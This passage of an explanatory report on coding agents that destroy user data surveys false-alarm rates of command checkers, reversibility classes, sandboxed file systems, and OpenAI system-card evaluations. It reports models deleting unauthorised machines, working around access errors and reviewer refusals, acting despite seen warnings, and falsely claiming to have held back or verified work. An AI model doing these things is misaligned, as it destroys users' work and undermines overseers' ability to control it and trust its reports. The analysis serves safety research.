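### Ten destructive commands in 10,000

False alarms matter more when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose that an agent runs 10,000 commands, 10 of which would destroy something the user wants. A checker catches 95% of destructive commands and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones:

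- of the 10 destructive commands, it flags 9.5 on average
- of the 9,990 harmless commands, it flags 999

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study averaged roughly ten actions per user message, and at that rate a user would get about one false alarm per message. After a few hundred false alarms, many people would also approve a command that was actually dangerous.

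The next table applies the measured rates for CARE and its rivals to the same invented 10,000 commands.

| Checker | Destructive commands flagged, of 10 | Harmless commands flagged, of 9,990 | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 5.0 | 0 | all |
| CARE | 8.8 | 91 | 1 in 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder as a judge | 8.5 | 1,124 | 1 in 134 |
| Granite Guardian | 9.2 | 4,585 | 1 in 498 |

The text patterns flagged none of the 329 harmless commands in the sample, but their true false-alarm rate may not be zero. A checker that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless commands has about a one-in-five chance of flagging none in a sample of that size, and it would raise about 50 false alarms in the 10,000 commands considered here. Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for CARE but assume that 1% of commands are dangerous, ten times the share used here. CARE then catches about 76 of the 100 dangerous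 commands and raises 90 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms are real.

Making a checker stricter doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises more false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested CARE without its judge and lowered the cutoff score from 0.15 to 0.10, so that it allowed fewer commands. Detection rose from 75.9% to 96.8%, but false alarms rose from 1.8% to 23.1%.

False alarms can also prevent an agent from completing harmless tasks. In a test of 300 such tasks, with up to five attempts at each, an agent completed 65.3% both with no checker and with CARE, compared with 57.7% with Qwen3-Coder as the judge and 49.3% with Granite Guardian.

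A model judge can have a much lower false-alarm rate, as Claude Code's automatic mode shows. gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's figures for 10,000 real tool calls, gives a rate of 8.5% after a quick first stage and 0.4% for the full process. At 0.4%, the invented example would produce about 40 false alarms. The comparison with CARE is loose because tool calls include reading and editing files as well as shell commands.

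When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If auto mode mistakenly blocked 10% of actions, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 200 actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Anthropic, which sells the product, also says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including a study with 1,053 paid testers. But manual review is a low standard if people approve prompts without reading them.

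### Five classes of reversibility

A harness can check whether anyone could undo an action, rather than whether the action is dangerous. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes. The examples are git and database tools, each with its draft label.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | changes nothing | showing staged changes |
| R1 | the earlier state can be restored exactly | making a commit |
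| R2 | a known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | creating a table |
| R3 | recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | unstaging changes |
| R4 | nobody can undo it | running an SQL statement that writes data |

An agent may carry out R0 and R1 actions on its own, but by default it must ask about the rest. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

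Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which programs offer tools to language models. The standard lets tool makers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools that had usable ones. The resulting class differed from their own label for 118 tools and was milder for 33 of those. Ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry had hints that converted to R0.

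It isn't clear which side is right, because the registry's labels are drafts that AI helped to write. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. The paper acknowledges that this was not an independent check. The low match suggests that the classes leave a lot to interpretation, such as whether sending other people a notification makes a change irreversible.

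In the git experiments, the registry undoes a commit with a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files and staging area unchanged. This restored everything Waghmare and Sufi measured after an ordinary commit, but it failed when the commit had completed a pending merge.

During a merge, git saves the ID of the other branch's latest commit in a file called `MERGE_HEAD`, which the next commit uses to record that the two histories have joined. The soft reset restored the branch position, the staged contents and the working files, but not `MERGE_HEAD`. Committing again then creates an ordinary commit with the merged contents but no record of the merge, so the same conflicts may return the next time somebody merges that branch. The same `git commit` command can therefore be fully undone by a soft reset in one repository state but not in another.

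An undo can also destroy work done in the meantime. If a colleague commits after the agent, moving the branch back one commit removes the colleague's commit and keeps the agent's. Dropping a table that the agent created deletes any rows added since, and restoring a saved copy of a file erases later edits. These losses depend on what happens after the command runs, so no advance check could predict them. A check just before the undo can help. In the tests, comparing the branch's current position with the expected one stopped the reset and kept the colleague's commit.

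The tests used small local examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. They didn't cover simultaneous changes or production systems, and they don't show that the classes reduce harm. The classes also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, most of which didn't involve the shell, Waghmare and Sufi's policy would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

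### Running the command and holding back its effects

Zhong and colleagues avoid having to predict whether a command is dangerous. Their Linux file system, YoloFS, lets an agent's command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. If an agent ran `rm -rf "$HOME"` and had permission to use that directory, YoloFS would record the files as deleted and hide them from the agent, but the originals would stay on the disk. The user would see a list of the deletions and could reject them.

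By default, YoloFS also records a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so the user would have had to catch them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded about as often as those without it and asked the user fewer questions.

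This method shows which photographs a command deleted, which the user could not learn from reading `rm -rf build/*`. But the user still has to read the list, and may miss one important file among 4,000 generated ones. YoloFS also covers only files on the machine. A force push, a `DELETE` sent to a database server or a `volumeDelete` request to Railway takes effect elsewhere, so only the service that receives it can delay it.

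## Why coding agents run these commands

Filters and protected file systems limit the damage from a destructive command regardless of why an agent ran it. How to get agents to write fewer such commands depends on the cause, and the incidents so far have not all had the same cause.

### Three failures that produce the same command

Suppose that a coding agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1` in Ana's project and destroys her uncommitted edits. At least three different failures could lead to that command:

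| Failure | What happened here | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood command | the model treated a hard reset as if it kept uncommitted edits | better knowledge of git |
| Unknown state | the model was right about the command, but had last run `git status` before Ana saved her edits | a fresh check |
| Assumed permission | `git status` listed Ana's edits, and the model discarded them anyway | a clear rule, or a question to Ana |

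The log would show the same command, the same line of output and an exit status of zero for each of these failures. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes before it acts (its chain of thought).

The published incidents vary in how clearly they fit one failure:

| Loss | Likeliest failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythic Society archive | misunderstood command | the text of the command contains the quoting mistake |
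| Website on Supabase | misunderstood command | the agent was already connected to production, but apparently didn't allow for Prisma emptying a shadow database |
| Databases wiped through an `.env` file | unknown state | nothing in the commands named production |
| DataTalks.Club | unknown state | `terraform destroy` worked as usual, with a different state file |
| Virtual machines at OpenAI | assumed permission | the user had named other machines |
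| Codex and `HOME` | misunderstood command or unknown state | depends on which reconstruction is right |
| PocketOS | unknown state, perhaps with assumed permission | mostly the agent's own account |
| Gemini CLI | unclear | the explanations conflict |

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model family, describes a case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's most capable model, to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. When Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed git worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

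Sol had the names that the user authorised and could see that these were different, so this is a fairly clear case of assumed permission. It also seems not to have checked for uncommitted work. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted work unless the command includes `--force`.

The DataTalks.Club case is more complicated than the table suggests. Claude had unpacked the old state file itself, so the relevant fact was somewhere in the conversation. More information may not help an agent that already has the fact it needs and doesn't use it.

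There is less evidence that models misunderstand ordinary commands. The commands that models wrote in Althoubi's test were all valid, but a model can still be wrong about what a valid command does.

### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations, including `git clean -xfd` and forced pushes. OpenAI had also noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task.

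It responded by changing the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. While the agent worked, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. The agent received a reward if it didn't revert them.

Suppose the agent is rewriting `parser.py`, and the simulated user changes `dates.py`, which the parser depends on. The tests now fail. Running `git checkout -- dates.py` would restore the old file and make the tests pass, but destroy the user's edit. A reward based only on passing tests would favour this shortcut, whereas the added reward favours keeping the edit and either adapting the parser or asking the user about the conflict.

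OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether the training had worked. Testers add simulated user changes to the project, give the agent a task and check whether the changes survive. The score, called destructive action avoidance, runs from 0 to 1. A separate evaluation covers long tasks in which the agent has to undo its own work while leaving the user's work in place.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | User work preserved, long tasks | Own changes perfectly reverted, long tasks |
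|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | | |

The rise from 0.76 to 0.88 fits OpenAI's claim that the training helped, but it doesn't isolate the training's effect. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex at the same time, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user, and the two models differ in other ways.

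The instructions also make the later fall to 0.83 harder to interpret. OpenAI tested earlier models with extra prompting to be cautious, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without it. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the 0.88 it now gives for GPT-5.5 was measured with that prompting. If it was, Sol did almost as well with less prompting.

An agent that does nothing would get a perfect avoidance score, since it would never overwrite anything. OpenAI therefore adds a measure for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that also requires a correct solution. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 0.44 on it. GPT-5.5 left the user's changes intact in 88% of runs, but it failed the task in half of those. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, do worse on both measures.

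### Undoing three hours of work

The long-task results are much lower. Suppose an agent edits twelve files over three hours while Ana edits two of the same files, and she then asks the agent to undo everything it did. Running `git restore .` would discard her unstaged edits along with the agent's. To undo only its own edits, the agent has to work out who made each change, perhaps long after it made its first edit.

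OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the company also trained its agents on this situation, using simulated user work that nobody had told the agent to protect. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work in 53% of cases and perfectly reverted its own changes in 18%.

GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 0.08 and 0.01 on the same measures, lower than its predecessor, even though it scored higher on destructive action avoidance. Learning to leave a user's fresh edits alone evidently didn't teach it to tell its own edits from the user's at the end of a long task, a gap that a single score for "destructive actions" would have hidden.

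OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score for perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while the score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. Most of the improvement was therefore in undoing the agent's own edits. The tasks are deliberately hard, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or say how much of the user's work had to survive to count as preserved. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often GPT-5.5 damages real projects.

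### Severe unauthorised actions in simulated work

OpenAI also estimates how often a new model would do something seriously wrong in everyday use. Its deployment simulation works like this:

1. It takes real conversations in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent, and cuts each one off before the agent's last turn.
2. The new model writes that turn instead.
3. Another model supplies the results of the new model's commands, using a copy of the original code, so that nothing real changes.
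4. A monitor, also a language model, reads the reasoning and the actions and assigns a severity from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. The monitor has never correctly assigned severity 4 outside artificial tests.

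| Models compared | Result at severity 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 | 0.01% for both |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | higher for Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 0.135% for Sol, 0.063% for Astra (severity 3 or above) |

OpenAI reports the increase for GPT-5.6 without giving a figure, and stresses that the absolute rate stayed low. It saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of Sol, which is some evidence that the simulation works.

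OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol received 73 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, about one in 743, and Astra received 34, about one in 1,595. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The rates of severe conduct for GPT-5.5 (0.01%) and Sol (0.135%) can't be compared directly, because they come from different sets of conversations and OpenAI increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11 in between.

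Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

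The monitor also makes mistakes. In an earlier check, OpenAI ran it repeatedly on 21 real transcripts that people had classified as severe, and it flagged them 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases, it gave a severe rating only 69% of the time.

Astra did receive more flags than Sol in one category, searching for credentials. That category matters because the PocketOS deletion began when an agent found an access token in an unrelated file. OpenAI may have published newer figures than Astra's, since its *Deployment safety* page now lists documents for other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra.

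### Agents that have the information and continue

A destructive command often follows a sign that something is wrong, such as a missing folder or a login that doesn't match. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Xun Liu, Yi Evie Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they see such signs. It covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it allows comparisons between companies' models that OpenAI's own scores don't.

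The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. Where acting is wrong, the agent passes only if it refuses or asks for clarification and, if the task involves changing something, doesn't make the change. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right.

| Model | Both tasks in a pair correct | Held back, when it could do the ordinary task |
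|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 effectively tied for the lead on pairs, Gemini because it was better at completing tasks and Opus because it was better at holding back. Across all 17 models, agents correctly acted in 80.6% of cases and correctly held back in 59.1%.

In some tasks, the problem appears only after the agent starts using its tools. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output, so a lack of information can't explain those failures. The agents continued anyway, much as Claude did with the unpacked state file.

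The models were no more careful when an action would change something, whereas a person would normally take more care before deleting a file than before describing it. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report.

Agents can also do things in the wrong order. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but gives contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it drops a database table before checking that the table's backup can be restored.

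A language-model pipeline generated the tasks, and each model attempted each task only once. Most of the tasks involve things like bookings, documents and payments, not shell commands, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. The result on ignored warnings will probably hold up better than the ranking.

OpenAI reports similar behaviour in two of its tests. In one, the agent met a barrier such as an "AccessDenied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. In the other, Codex's automatic reviewer refused a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, and Astra never did.

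Most of the barriers in the first test were low-stakes, and some of the workarounds might have been harmless. But many safeguards in command-line tools are error messages of this kind, including the one AWS returns when someone tries to delete a protected database.

### How strong the proposed causes are

Five explanations come up repeatedly, with quite different support:

| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Status |
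|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | agents that saw a list of changes after each command often repaired the damage | partly measured |
| Unverified success | reconstructions of incidents such as Gemini CLI's | conjectured |
| Nested quoting | the Mythic Society's command | shown in one case; frequency unmeasured |
| Over-broad reading of permission | flagged reasoning in simulated work; the effect of a confirmation policy | measured, mainly by OpenAI |
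| Training in disposable environments | indirect signs | conjectured |

A command's effect can depend on state that its text doesn't show, but it is harder to establish how much this contributes to agents' mistakes. The YoloFS results suggest that showing agents what each command changed helps. Some agents in AGENTABSTAIN ignored warnings, though, which suggests a limit to how much such information helps.

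An agent can easily take a lack of output as confirmation that a command did what was intended. Checking after each step, as Gupta wanted Gemini CLI to do, helps only when a later step does the damage. A check after `rm -rf ~/` would only have confirmed the loss. But if Ana's agent had listed the target after moving January's notes, it would have found a file instead of a folder and could have stopped before February's notes replaced them.

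**Nested quoting.** This is the best-documented mechanism on the list, because anyone can confirm the fault in the Mythic Society's command by running a harmless version of it. But the evidence is a single command, and it doesn't show that models make this mistake more often than people do. Harnesses may make quoting harder, because a model often has to write its command inside a structured message that needs its own quotation marks and escape characters.

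According to OpenAI, misaligned conduct in coding tasks generally comes from eagerness to finish and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. This explanation is based on a monitor's interpretation of the models' reasoning, not only on outcomes. In OpenAI's tests, Sol also described planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did. A model that describes a deletion in advance has recognized that the command deletes something, though it may have misunderstood the command in other ways.

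The best experimental evidence comes from simulated office work in applications such as email and project management. Without special instructions, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases. When OpenAI gave it a confirmation policy, which specified when to pause for the user's approval, the rate fell to 0.0%. The policy added no information about the files or software, which suggests that Sol's destructive actions came from not asking permission rather than from a lack of knowledge. Astra's rate was 0.0% with and without the policy. These results may not fully apply to work in a terminal.

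Assumed permission is the best-measured cause partly because OpenAI built tools to measure it, but that doesn't mean it causes most losses. OpenAI's monitor looks for misaligned conduct, which might not include an honest mistake with `$HOME` or a quotation mark, even one that wiped a disk.

OpenAI is more certain that severe misconduct increased with GPT-5.6 than about why. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning settings is partly responsible, and says that instructions urging persistence can make the problem worse. GPT-5.5 had shown a related problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI found that it more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on code changes, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

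**Training in disposable environments.** Developers usually train coding models in temporary copies of a project, which they discard afterwards. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, deleting a folder that no test uses does not lower the reward. The model could therefore learn habits that would be disastrous on somebody's laptop.

This explanation is plausible. The simulated-user training was in effect an attempt to put something of value into the practice projects, and the improved scores that followed are consistent with the explanation. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their practice projects contained valuable files, which the published comparisons don't do.

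OpenAI raises the possibility that an agent may also act carelessly because it mistakes a real system for a practice one. In the same document, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, though those were security incidents rather than accidental deletions. Suspecting a simulation could also make an agent more careful, if it concludes that somebody is grading its conduct.

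### Why a confession is weak evidence

After a loss, people often ask the agent why it ran the command, and the answer can be frank. Gemini wrote that it had failed catastrophically, and the PocketOS agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. But a model has no stored record of its motives, so it writes a new explanation from the conversation so far. Another model given the same transcript could write an equally convincing one.

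The wording of the question can also influence the agent's answer. A user who writes "You ignored my freeze and destroyed everything" has already supplied an explanation, and an apologetic reply will tend to accept it. The reply would probably be much the same whether the agent had overlooked the freeze, misunderstood the command or queried the wrong database.

Some of these statements were false. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he got his data back. Tests have found that other agents make false claims too. Xun Liu and colleagues report that in 115 runs of AGENTABSTAIN, 2.6% of the total analysed, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. OpenAI reports that Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its own reasoning indicated that it hadn't.

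An agent's confession can still help people find the relevant part of the log. When Claude identified `~/` as the cause of the December 2025 loss, anyone with the log could check whether it was there and work out what the shell would do with it. They would have no similar way to check a claim about why Claude had written it.

Reasoning written before the command is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because later questions and the outcome can't have influenced it. But it is still incomplete. According to OpenAI, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so investigators may learn less from such reasoning in future.

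### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Calculating a loss rate requires the number of losses and the number of occasions on which a loss could have happened. Public reports supply neither. Suppose users report 20 losses in 2 million sessions with one agent and 5 losses in 100,000 sessions with another. The second agent's reported rate is five times as high, at 50 per million sessions compared with 10, but a reader who saw only the number of reports would think the first agent was worse.

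The count of losses is also unreliable. People don't report losses they haven't noticed, and a silent deletion may go unnoticed for months. Someone who restores a folder from a backup in five minutes has little reason to write about it. Dramatic losses and well-known victims attract press coverage, which prompts other users to come forward, so a surge in reports may partly reflect publicity.

Many reports are also hard to check. A since-deleted Reddit post reported the loss of 48,218 files. Without the post and its log, nobody can establish which command ran, what permissions the agent had or whether the files could be recovered.

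Incident databases have the same problems and can add new ones. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry based on press articles, with an explanation written by a language model. It attributes the losses partly to the system misinterpreting instructions and permissions. The entry is dated 12 July, four days before Willison reposted Sottiaux's explanation that the model had most commonly deleted `$HOME` by mistake. A researcher sorting entries by cause would put this one under assumed permission, while OpenAI's account describes a technical error.

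Reports are good evidence that a kind of failure exists, and sometimes of how it works, but not of which agent is safest.

The companies that run these agents know how many sessions take place and could check a random sample for lost data. OpenAI has called the Codex deletions extremely rare without saying how many sessions there were. Its deployment simulation has a known number of tasks, but they come from OpenAI's own employees, and severity 3 includes much besides lost data. None of the four severe Astra cases OpenAI describes is a deletion, so 0.063% can't be used to estimate how often Astra deletes somebody's work.
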